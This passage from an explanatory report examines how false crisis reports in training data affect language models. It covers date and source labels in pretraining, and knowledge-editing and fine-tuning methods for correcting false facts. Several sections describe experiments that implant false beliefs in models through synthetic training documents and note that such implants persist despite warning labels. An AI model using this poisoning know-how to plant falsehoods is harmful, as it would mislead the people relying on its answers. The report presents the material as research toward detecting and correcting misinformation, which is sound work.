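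The models rejected 93 per cent of fabrications that at least one certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76 per cent of the rest. They also echoed the wording of fact-checks published early enough to be in their training data. This suggests that corrections in the training data had an effect. If so, publishers who leave a correction online instead of deleting the article may help models reject the false report.

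The researchers describe that part of their analysis as exploratory. Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent claims, which other journalists are more likely to have covered. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from that other coverage. A fairer comparison would match each fact-checked fabrication with an equally prominent one that was not fact-checked.

Researchers can also rule out retrieval by running open models offline. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and three versions that other developers had trained further for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. In English, Ukrainian and Russian, they asked the models about ten contested wartime narratives, two of which denied Russian atrocities in Bucha and Mariupol. For some questions, the model had to divide 100 per cent between two opposing accounts.

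A Ukrainian-oriented version resisted the Russian narratives least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented version rejected them most firmly. The researchers conclude that the content of the training text, its languages and the form of the question matter more than the community a model is meant for. The same model can therefore seem to hold different beliefs in different languages, which a test in English alone would miss. But most of the ten narratives concern history and politics, and the study can't link any answer to a number of training documents.

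Scores from fact-checking tests are harder to interpret. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models labelled claims using only their built-in knowledge. They scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight, however rare it is. Curated evidence improved the results more than reasoning or web search did. A model can score low without believing most of the false claims. If the labels distinguish "false" from "mostly false", a model that confuses the two loses marks even though it recognised that the claim was wrong.

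Models can also give outdated answers to questions unrelated to propaganda. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested several chatbots with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented old rules or figures as current. A chatbot that still gives an early death toll from a disaster makes the same kind of mistake, and auditors should record it separately from belief in a hoax.

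The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace, a tracing tool, searches the training text of the institute's Olmo models for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. If an answer about the *Maren Lund* contained a rare phrase from the deleted bomb story, the tool could find surviving copies of the story there. It would miss a reworded version, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. A fact-check that quotes the bomb story would also match.

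### How to run a cleaner test

Researchers could combine these methods in one study of a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. They would start with false crisis reports from well before the cutoff, so that later findings had time to enter the corpus. They would match each one with an early report that proved true, about a similar event and from a similar outlet. A model that answers "a bomb" when asked about both a real bombing and the *Maren Lund* may just be defaulting to the most dramatic cause.

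Next, the researchers would count the documents in the corpus that support each version. They could use a keyword search and then a language model to sort these into pages that assert the false claim, pages that assert the true one and pages that refute the false one. The count has to include translations and rewordings. They should also record whether the original publisher corrected the article, left it unchanged or deleted it, because the effect of deletion is one of the main things they want to measure.

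Researchers would then test the base model and its assistant version with search off. They could calculate the base model's preference score, which compares the probabilities of the true and false answers. The assistant would answer reworded questions in several languages, complete tasks that depend on the claim and respond to objections. If the base model favours the false claim about the bomb and the assistant does not, assistant training has hidden or removed the claim. If neither favours it, the false reports had too little effect to measure.

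Some false claims are simply plausible, so the study needs a baseline. The researchers could put the same questions to an older model that finished training before the events. They could then test whether the change in score follows the document counts:

new score − old score = a + b × log((T + 1) / (F + 1))

T is the number of documents that support the true version, and F is the number that support the false one. Adding 1 to each avoids dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. The constant a captures changes unrelated to the counts, such as a general improvement in the newer model. If b is close to zero, the counts make almost no difference. If b is 1 and a is zero, 10 true documents and 30 false ones lower the score by 1.04, which multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the true one by about 2.8.

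Events from after the newer model's cutoff would provide another check. Neither model can have learned about them, so any false answers must be guesses.

Such a study needs many different claims. Suppose models give a false answer for 5 per cent of comparison claims and 10 per cent of claims with surviving false reports. The researchers would need about 430 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the second figure were 20 per cent, about 70 in each group would be enough. Asking the same question many times doesn't help much, because the answers all concern one claim. Alyukov and colleagues, for example, collected 416 answers from only 13 questions.

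Retracted scientific papers could supply some of the claims. Each has a publication date and usually a dated retraction notice, and copies and citations often remain after the retraction. Researchers could compare what a model accepts from retracted papers with what it accepts from sound papers of the same age and field. They would have to exclude papers retracted for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, since those findings may be correct. Retracted papers also stay in circulation for years, so they resemble long-lived errors more than a news story that quickly disappears.

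A false claim may appear in many documents because it is plausible, and a model may favour it for the same reason. Even a clear relationship between document counts and model answers would therefore not prove that the documents caused the answers. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same corpus, but removing the false reports from one model's copy, much as O'Brien and colleagues removed text on biology. Any difference in the answers beyond the normal variation between training runs would then come from the reports.

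## Labelling training text with dates and sources

Developers usually shuffle documents before pretraining, so a report from a disaster's first hour may appear right after the official findings published a year later. The model normally receives neither date. Developers could put a date or web address at the top of each document, which would help the model keep conflicting accounts apart.

### Four dates for one article

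Suppose the *Maren Lund* sinks on 10 May. A regional site copies the bomb story on 11 May, changes a sentence on 13 May, and receives a visit from a crawler on 20 May. The article then has four dates, and text extraction affects them differently:

| Date | Where it appears | After text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Event (10 May) | In the prose, often only as "last night" | Remains, but may mean little without the publication date |
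| Publication (11 May) | Dateline, page code or web address | Often missing from the text |
| Last edit (13 May) | Page code or a line under the headline, if anywhere | Usually missing |
| Crawl (20 May) | The WARC record | Missing from the text, but easy to add back |

When an article has no date label, its text rarely supplies the date. In the news collection that Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) used for training in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, about 3.9 per cent of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1 per cent mentioned the year of publication. Each article's publication date came from its web address or page code. Such dates can be wrong, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that a wrong date can let later information into a model whose training data should stop at an earlier year.

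The crawl date is the easiest date to obtain, and for fast news crawls it is a fair substitute for the publication date. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable version of Common Crawl's news archive, reports that the crawler fetched most articles within the month of publication. The main monthly crawls, however, keep returning to old pages. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report that only about 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in the 2024 and 2025 crawls they used were new. If a crawler returns to the regional site in November, the unchanged bomb story gets a November crawl date and looks newer than the investigators' findings from May.

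Collection dates can mislead models, at least in a prompt. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models saw an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page. Each version was labelled with its true date and a collection date, the day it had supposedly been fetched. One collection date was the day the question asked about, and the other was the day after. Swapping the collection dates so that the older version had the matching one lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. The experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from crawl dates in training, but it is a good reason to prefer publication dates and to name the kind of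 date in the label.

### How a model learns an answer for each date

With a date label, the penalty in pretraining becomes

penalty = −log P(next token | date, all the tokens before it)

The model can then learn p(answer | question, date), a separate set of probabilities for each date, instead of one set for all dates.

Suppose rescuers have counted 11 dead six hours after the *Maren Lund* sinks, 48 after two days and 63 after a month. Press interest fades, so the corpus has 60 articles with the first figure, 30 with the second and 10 with the third. Without dates, a model that matches these frequencies gives the final toll a probability of only 10 per cent. Its average penalty is

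−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.3 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.90

Whether a label helps depends on how precise it is:

| Label | Probability of "63" when the label gives the date of the last report | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.90 |
| Year | 10% | 0.90 |
| Month | 100% | 0.57 |
| Day | 100% | 0 |

The year label is useless here because all three figures come from the same year. A month label separates the June figure from the two May figures, but not the May figures from each other. Zhao and Zhu (2026) show in *Specialists Learn Faster* that the most a date can lower the average penalty equals the mutual information between the date and the answer, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Most published experiments use years, which work for changes of job or government but are far too coarse for the first week of a disaster.

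A question put to the model also needs a date. An assistant's instructions often include the current date, but no training document is dated after the cutoff, so for later dates the model has to rely on the most recent figure in its training data.

### What time-labelled training has achieved

Dhingra and colleagues further trained T5, an older Google model, on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They hid names and dates in the text and had the model fill them in. One version received a prefix such as "year: 2014" and another received the same articles without it. A third approach used nine separate models, one for each year. The test asked about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. The scores measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100:

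| Training | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix gave a small but consistent improvement at this model size. The smallest model tested gained nothing, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, gained about two points. When asked who led the British government in 2011, the model trained without the prefix named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, apparently because she was more prominent in the training period. The model trained with the prefix correctly named David Cameron.

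None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019–20 mainly because it carried unchanged facts forward.

Later studies have examined the order of the training text as well as its labels. Zhao and Zhu trained models of up to 682 million parameters on invented biographies whose details, such as employer, changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on each person's records in chronological order could answer questions about the latest facts but no longer about earlier ones. Models trained on dated records in random order could answer questions about any period.

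The training order also determined whether the models used the date labels. In chronological training, neighbouring records of the same person usually agree, so the year adds almost nothing and the model makes little use of it. When the records are shuffled, the model may receive two employers for one person in quick succession and needs the year to tell them apart. Date labels are therefore more useful in shuffled training, which developers already do.

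Models trained on records in chronological order later needed 27 to 58 per cent fewer training steps to learn a new or replacement fact. Zhao and Zhu combined the benefits of shuffling and ordering by shuffling the older records and putting only the recent ones in order. However, each record was correct for its year, so the study shows how models handle facts that change, but not how they handle reports that were wrong from the start.

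Another way to keep periods apart is to train separate models. *TiMoE* (2025) trains expert models on two-year slices of text and switches off those that cover periods after the question's date. On the paper's own test, this did about 3 per cent better than other models of similar size. *DatedGPT* (2026) consists of twelve models, each trained from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. These designs stop a model from using later information, but a one- or two-year slice would usually contain both the bomb story and the bow-door findings.

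### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

A model's effective cutoff can be years earlier than its stated one. For the RedPajama models, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia is mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to old copies of articles in web crawls and to deduplication that misses many of them. Some of the duplicates they found differed only in spacing. The RefinedWeb corpus excluded Wikipedia's own address but still took in copies of its articles from other sites.

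Repeated copies of the newest version can outweigh the old ones. The Pile, an earlier corpus, included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it predicted the March 2020 versions of articles best. Deduplicating the Pile removed those deliberate repeats, and the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated corpus had an earlier effective cutoff. A developer could likewise repeat the corrected version of a crisis report, but only after deduplication.

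Tests based on events can give a later cutoff date than tests based on versions of a page. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events and finds that Grok-4's answers stay accurate for events up to late 2024, when refusals rise sharply. A model can therefore correctly report that a ferry sank shortly before its cutoff, even if it learned mostly from early accounts of the sinking. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) similarly finds that all the models it tested did worse on more recent medical guidelines, possibly because fewer documents had cited them.

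A model may also misjudge the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana described December 2024 as being in the future, although its documented cutoff is June 2025. If the instructions don't include the current date, a date-conditioned model that makes this mistake could answer as though the first reports were the latest.

Further training on newer crawls helps, but it also replays old text. Öncel and colleagues continued the pretraining of six open models on crawls from after their cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 on the 0-to-1 macro F1 scale. Five also improved on news from before their cutoffs, which the researchers attribute mainly to pages that the crawler had fetched again. The averages include many changes in both directions. On true-or-false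 questions about later news, OLMo2-7B corrected 25.3 per cent of its answers but got wrong another 13.1 per cent that it had previously got right.

*TiC-LM* (2025), which simulates training on 114 successive Common Crawl collections, found that models forgot much of the older ones unless the developer kept mixing them in. Forgetting may have been a bigger problem in this study because the sequence was longer. Training only on the newest text doesn't prevent forgetting, and mixing in old crawls brings back uncorrected copies of false reports, which is another reason to label the old text.

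### Adding the web address

Source labels are easier to obtain than reliable dates, because web corpora usually keep each page's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document for the first 90 per cent of training. They trained the model to predict the document's text but not the label. They left the labels out of the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well after 160 billion tokens as one trained without labels did after 240 billion.

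The labels also gave users some control over the answers. On a common-sense test, the model answered 60.9 per cent of questions correctly when prompts began with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, compared with 53.6 per cent when they began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also influenced the answers, so the model had evidently learned to associate different kinds of site with different kinds of text.

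That is weaker than learning which sites to believe. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the models did as well on the standard tests. The benefit therefore came from knowing which documents belonged together, not from recognising a respected name. Labels describing a page's topic also worked about as well. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) confirms the benefit of web addresses, finding that training with them on 60 billion tokens matched training without them on 100 billion. But it finds no faster learning from quality scores or topic labels. The topic results may differ because of how specific the labels were, since Gao and colleagues generated a short topic phrase for each page.

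Labels can also make models worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that those trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden context from a short prompt, though they caught up when prompts were longer. "What sank the *Maren Lund*?" is a short prompt that doesn't indicate whether the user wants the first evening's news or the official findings.

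### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source's later statements if its earlier ones were reliable. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as one showing that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

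In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the model must have carried it over from the first. The effect was small, but stronger in larger models.

The researchers then made the tags wrong some of the time. When a tag was right about 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. It absorbed some wrong definitions from the reliable source better than correct ones from the unreliable source. If the same happened with news, a mistake in a trusted newspaper could influence the model more than an accurate report on an obscure site. That would be a problem in the first hours of a crisis, when good newspapers make mistakes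 and witnesses may post accurate accounts on sites with poor records.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which citing well-known institutions did not affect how firmly a model believed a false claim. But only one of the two studies used training data that linked the source to accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained on thousands of examples in which the tag predicted whether a statement was right. In the documents that Slocum and colleagues wrote, every source supported the same false claim, so training did not reward the model for distinguishing between sources.

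Ordinary pretraining falls somewhere in between, because text from reliable sites probably agrees with other text more often, but most corpora remove the address that would identify the site. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found little sign that current models have learned to distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones well. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different number. The models changed their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, although both effects were weak. Larger and newer models were no better. The test covered claims in a prompt, so it can't rule out that sources have more influence during training.

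Even an explicit warning may not stop a model from learning a false claim. Slocum and colleagues put a notice above their training documents stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the model readily recognised such documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still increased its belief in the claim, though less than without the notice. Marking the bomb story as "withdrawn" but leaving its text unchanged might therefore reduce a model's belief in it without preventing that belief entirely.

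### What dates and sources leave out

A date shows that the bomb story was an early report, but not whether it was false. Many early reports are right. For example, 7News correctly named Ahmed al Ahmed within hours of the Bondi attack. A model that learned to discount all first-day reports would also discount the accurate ones.

Dates help most when the corpus includes a later account. If the publisher deletes the bomb story and the crawls miss the reports about the bow door, the latest accounts in the corpus are the copies from May. In December, a model that carries the last known answer forward, as the dated T5 model did, would still give a bomb as the cause.

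A source label doesn't solve this either, since the same local site published both the bomb story and the bow-door story. The missing information is what happened to the claim:

| Field | Entry for the *Maren Lund* |
|---|---|
| Claim | A bomb sank the ferry |
| First seen | 10 May, on the local news site |
| Corrected | No correction published |
| Withdrawn | 12 May |
| Reason | Investigators found that a faulty bow door let in the water |

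Publishers can already supply parts of this record in machine-readable form. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines, has fields for the publication date, the last modification date and the text of a correction. The modification date alone is weak evidence of a factual change, because it changes whether the publisher fixes a spelling mistake or revises a cause of death. Schema.org has no dedicated field for recording that an article was withdrawn and why, and if a publisher deletes the page, its markup is lost too.

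Fact-checkers use a related format called ClaimReview. It records the claim, the verdict and the date of the check, and it can link to pages where the claim appeared. The record is on the fact-checker's own site, so it stays available when the original publisher deletes the story, but it exists only for claims that somebody has chosen to check.

Correction and fact-check markup normally sits in the page's code, which text extractors usually discard. None of the processing steps described for FineWeb, Dolma 3 or DCLM-Baseline uses this markup, and the public summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic are too general to show whether those companies use it.

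A developer who wanted to use such records would first have to match them to copies of the withdrawn stories on other sites, including reworded and translated ones. The experiments with warnings suggest that replacing a withdrawn story with its record, written out as a few plain sentences, would then be safer than keeping the story under a label. The model would still learn that early reports blamed a bomb, but from a text that also gives the bow door as the cause.

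## Correcting a model after training

Filters and labels help only with models that a developer has not yet trained. If a released model already produces the false claim that a bomb sank the *Maren Lund*, its developer can edit the weights to replace that claim, train the model further on the true account, or try to make it unlearn the false one. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model current sources each time somebody asks about the sinking.

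### How ROME rewrites one fact

Knowledge editing changes a specific fact in a trained model without retraining it. One of the best-known methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), grew out of an experiment to find where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer, then restored its internal activity at one token and one layer at a time. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at a single middle layer, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token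 separately.

ROME treats a matrix of weights in that block, W, as a store that maps a key k to a value v, so that Wk = v. The key represents the subject, and later layers use the value to work out facts about it. To store a new value for the same key, ROME replaces W with

W' = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | The key for the subject, averaged over a set of short random texts that end with its name |
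| v | The new value, which a search finds by looking for numbers that make the new answer probable without changing what kind of thing the subject is |
| Wk | The value that the store returns now, so v − Wk is the change it needs |
| C | A summary of the keys already in use, estimated from Wikipedia text by adding up kkᵀ for each key |
| C⁻¹ | The inverse of C, which steers the change away from directions that many keys use |
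| ᵀ | Turns a column of numbers into a row, so that u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a matrix the same size as W |

Real keys and values have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. In this one, the first number of a value stands for "bomb" and the second for "bow door". Suppose the store also holds entries for four ships that bombs really did sink, each with the key (1, 0), and one unrelated entry with the key (0, 1). Then C = [4, 0; 0, 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. Let W = [1, 0; 0, 0], and let the key for the *Maren Lund* be k = (1, 1).

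1. The store returns Wk = (1, 0), which means "bomb".
2. The new value is v = (0, 1), so the change needed is (−1, 1).
3. C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and multiplying this by k gives 1.25.
4. u = (−1, 1) / 1.25 = (−0.8, 0.8).
5. W' = [0.8, −0.8; 0.2, 0.8].

The store now returns exactly (0, 1) for the *Maren Lund*. For the four bombed ships it returns (0.8, 0.2), which still favours "bomb". Without C, it would return (0.5, 0.5) for them, and the edit would have erased the difference between a bombed ship and one with a faulty door. But this protection distorts the unrelated entry, whose value moves from (0, 0) to (−0.8, 0.8).

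ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. If the model also completes "The ferry destroyed by a bomb was the" with "*Maren Lund*", correcting that completion requires a separate edit.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

A developer correcting a year of news would need to change many facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to large batches with a method called MEMIT, which adds this change to W:

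Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the facts to edit, side by side, and R holds the change each value needs. C₀ is again a summary of existing keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the store to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT computes the best compromise between new facts and old ones. In the two-number example, with C₀ = C, a single MEMIT change would move the ferry's value only from (1, 0) to (0.44, 0.56). The compromise works much better in a real model. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once, GPT-J gave the new answer to the original question 96.7 per cent of the time and to a paraphrase 89.7 per cent of the time. When ROME made the same edits one after another, GPT-J gave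 the new answer to the original question only 21 per cent of the time. A batch of 10,000 MEMIT edits took about nine hours on GPT-J, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024).

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect stored facts more strictly. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then confines the edit to those directions. Since ΔPK₀ = 0,

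(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the store returns the same values for those keys as before.

Suppose only the four bombed ships need protection. Their keys leave the second direction free, so the edit can use W' = [1, −1; 0, 1]. This gives (0, 1) for the *Maren Lund* and exactly (1, 0) for the other ships. The calculation leaves out AlphaEdit's small penalty on large changes. If the unrelated entry needs protection too, no free direction remains and AlphaEdit can't change anything. A real layer has thousands of directions, but protecting enough entries can still use them all up.

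After 2,000 sequential edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9 per cent of facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. Even with AlphaEdit, its score fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent on related facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit guarantees preservation only for the sampled facts, and a model stores many others.

### What a corrected name should change

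A model trained in 2026 has probably learned the right name for the man who disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach. If one had learned the invented name instead, a full correction would affect its answers as follows:

| Question | Answer after a full correction |
|---|---|
| Who disarmed the gunman? | Ahmed al Ahmed, no longer Edward Crabtree |
| How old is he, and what is his job? | Al Ahmed's age and his work as a shop owner, no longer a 43-year-old IT professional |
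| What did he say in hospital? | Only al Ahmed's own words, with nothing from the invented interview |
| Whom did the prime minister visit? | Al Ahmed, two days after the attack |
| Who received any later award for it? | Al Ahmed |
| Who is Edward Crabtree in this story? | An invented man from a fake article |
| When was the attack, and how many people died? | No change |
| What does the model know about real people named Crabtree? | No change |

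ROME would be hard to apply even to the first row, because it looks up the subject by the last token of its name. Here the subject is a description that people can word in many ways, such as "the Bondi hero", "the man in the video" or "the bystander who took the gun". An edit made for one wording may not apply to the others.

If a developer removed every trace of the name, the model could not recognise the hoax when a user repeated it (sixth row).

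### What happens to linked facts

Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, a term from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which found that prominent editing methods often failed to make them. The usual methods still had this problem in 2026. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as a person's citizenship, using one sentence and six paraphrases for each fact. Across the methods in the study, the models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But when a question combined the new fact with one from earlier training, such as who is head of state of that person's country, the fine-tuned models were right only about 30 per cent of the time.

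Editing does not explain all of this failure. Without writing out their reasoning, the unedited models answered the same kind of question correctly only 51 to 54 per cent of the time, even with facts they had learned in pretraining. Models edited with AlphaEdit came close to that level, at 46 to 53 per cent, when the question named the subject of the edited fact, but scored only 2 to 12 per cent when it described the subject instead. An AlphaEdit correction made under the name "*Maren Lund*" might therefore have no effect on a question about the ferry that sank outside the harbour in May.

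Shi traces the fine-tuning failures to where training stores the new fact. A model uses an intermediate answer, such as the new country, to look up the next fact, so it needs that answer in its middle layers. Fine-tuning mostly affects the layers near the output, so the model can state the new country while its middle layers still represent the old one. When Shi inserted the right representation into the middle layers of one model, its accuracy on a sentence-completion version of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. LEGIBLE, a training method that targets those layers, reached 62 to 71 per cent accuracy on the original questions.

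LEGIBLE also damaged more of the models' other knowledge than AlphaEdit did. After a LEGIBLE edit, the models kept only 46 to 66 per cent of their correct answers on the same kind of fact about other subjects, compared with at least 93 per cent after AlphaEdit. A developer correcting a false name from the news would have to choose between a correction that spreads to linked facts and one that leaves other people's details alone.

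Writing the same fact into several layers also improves ROME's accuracy on two-step questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports a gain of 15.5 percentage points, a 96 per cent improvement, which implies that accuracy rose from about 16 to 32 per cent.

### Damage from many edits

A crisis produces corrections for weeks, so a developer would need to keep editing the same model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the editing method's original results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models tested preferred the new answer to the old one only 48 to 49 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8 per cent, for reasons Suresh and Hariharan could not explain, but two of the others had not recovered at all.

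Llama 3 8B also lost much of its general ability. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Two newer architectures, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, did badly within the first 2,000 edits, probably because their layers do not have the form AlphaEdit assumes. Edited models also often wrote incoherent text, although a fault in the published code may be part of the cause.

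Better algorithms may be able to solve the problems caused by long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes a method that remained effective through 2 million edits, while several earlier methods had become almost useless on some models by about 20,000.

Even a few edits about one subject are difficult to make, and the table for Bondi would need at least half a dozen. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for this case. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

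### Realistic tests give much lower scores

Many of the high scores come from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers, one error at a time. The methods succeeded about 96 per cent of the time under the usual test, but averaged 38.5 per cent when the edited Llama 2 model had to answer in the ordinary way.

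The usual test of an edited model gives it the correct earlier words of the answer as it produces each later word, and stops when the answer reaches the right length. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, was supposed to answer "April 1st". It wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which a test that stopped after two words would have marked correct.

The researchers then made 1,000 edits in sequence. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the corrected answer at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Models corrected by simple fine-tuning of one layer gave it 40.5 per cent of the time, but could then answer very few unrelated questions. *EtCon* (2025), which also tests long sequences under realistic conditions, reports average scores of 44 to 57 per cent for its own method, far above most competing methods, but the method preserved only 24 to 34 per cent of unrelated behaviour.

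An edit can also spread to questions where the new answer is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) includes prompts for which repeating the edited answer counts as a hallucination. AlphaEdit, an editing method, scored 96.4 on ordinary prompts, where higher is better, and 93.0 on these prompts, where lower is better.

Most editing methods also need a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, but newspaper corrections are written in prose. *EvoEdit* (2025) finds that several methods, when given free text, made a model's answers worse than before editing.

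### What should a corrected model believe?

Better algorithms would not settle what the linked answers should be. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) compare editing with belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should respond to new information. They argue that an edit often doesn't determine what else should change. For example, someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from a third country, and there is no agreed rule for how probable each option becomes.

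Retractions often rule out one explanation without establishing another. If the police announce that no bomb was aboard the *Maren Lund* but don't yet know what happened, the model should reassign the probability it gave to a bomb, but the announcement doesn't determine how to divide it among a fire, a collision and a leak. That depends on the model's other beliefs about ferries. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs. Two rational people with different background knowledge can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a researcher would need to know a model's earlier beliefs to judge how it revised them.

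An edit also does not include a source, because the editing algorithm receives only a prompt and a new answer. A person who hears that investigators have blamed the bow door can consider the investigators' track record, and may trust the site that reported a bomb a little less in future.

It may be unclear whose belief an edit changes. A base model has learned to continue text by many authors, and it may give one answer in the style of a tabloid and another in the style of an accident report. If so, an edit could succeed in one style and fail in another even if the editing method is sound.

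Hase and colleagues invented a world in which some facts made others more likely, so that their test questions would have definite right answers. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained a model with only 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens about this world and calculated how an ideal reasoner would respond to each edit. The edited model learned every new fact. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a linked question, the model gave the right new answer only 1 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

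The objection is weaker when an investigation has ended. The report on the *Maren Lund* names a cause, and the true account of Bondi includes al Ahmed's job and the date of the prime minister's visit. A developer can write down most of the linked answers and test them. The objection remains strong in the first days after a false report, when people know a claim is wrong but not what should replace it.

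### Further training on the true account

A developer can write or collect many documents that give the true account and continue ordinary training on them, instead of changing selected weights. The documents can also cover related facts, through articles about the bow door, interviews with investigators, and questions and answers about ferry safety.

The best evidence that this would work comes from experiments that implanted falsehoods. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of varied documents, the implanted facts affected related tasks and mostly persisted when the models were challenged, while changes made with the editing method AlphaEdit were shallow. Shi's result of 30 per cent for fine-tuning seems to conflict with this, possibly because Shi trained on only seven sentences per fact. The variety of the training text may matter more than the choice between editing and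 training.

Hase and colleagues, however, cite earlier work which found that it is easier to inject falsehoods into a model than to correct its mistakes, and they point out that nearly all editing tests turn true answers into false ones rather than the reverse. A correction also has to compete with whatever the model learned about the bomb. An announcement that only denies the bomb could even help sustain the false claim, since warnings above false documents reduced belief in those documents but did not prevent it. The new documents should therefore mostly describe the door.

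Correcting one fact this way takes few resources. But if each correction took 10,000 documents, or 5 million tokens, a thousand corrections would take 5 billion tokens, and someone would have to check the text.

Further training has side effects too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on documents about a single false fact kept their scores on standard tests but became worse at telling real things from invented ones. This may have happened because the documents were false, in which case true documents would do less harm. But continued training on ordinary web text also made OLMo2-7B get some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

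### Unlearning
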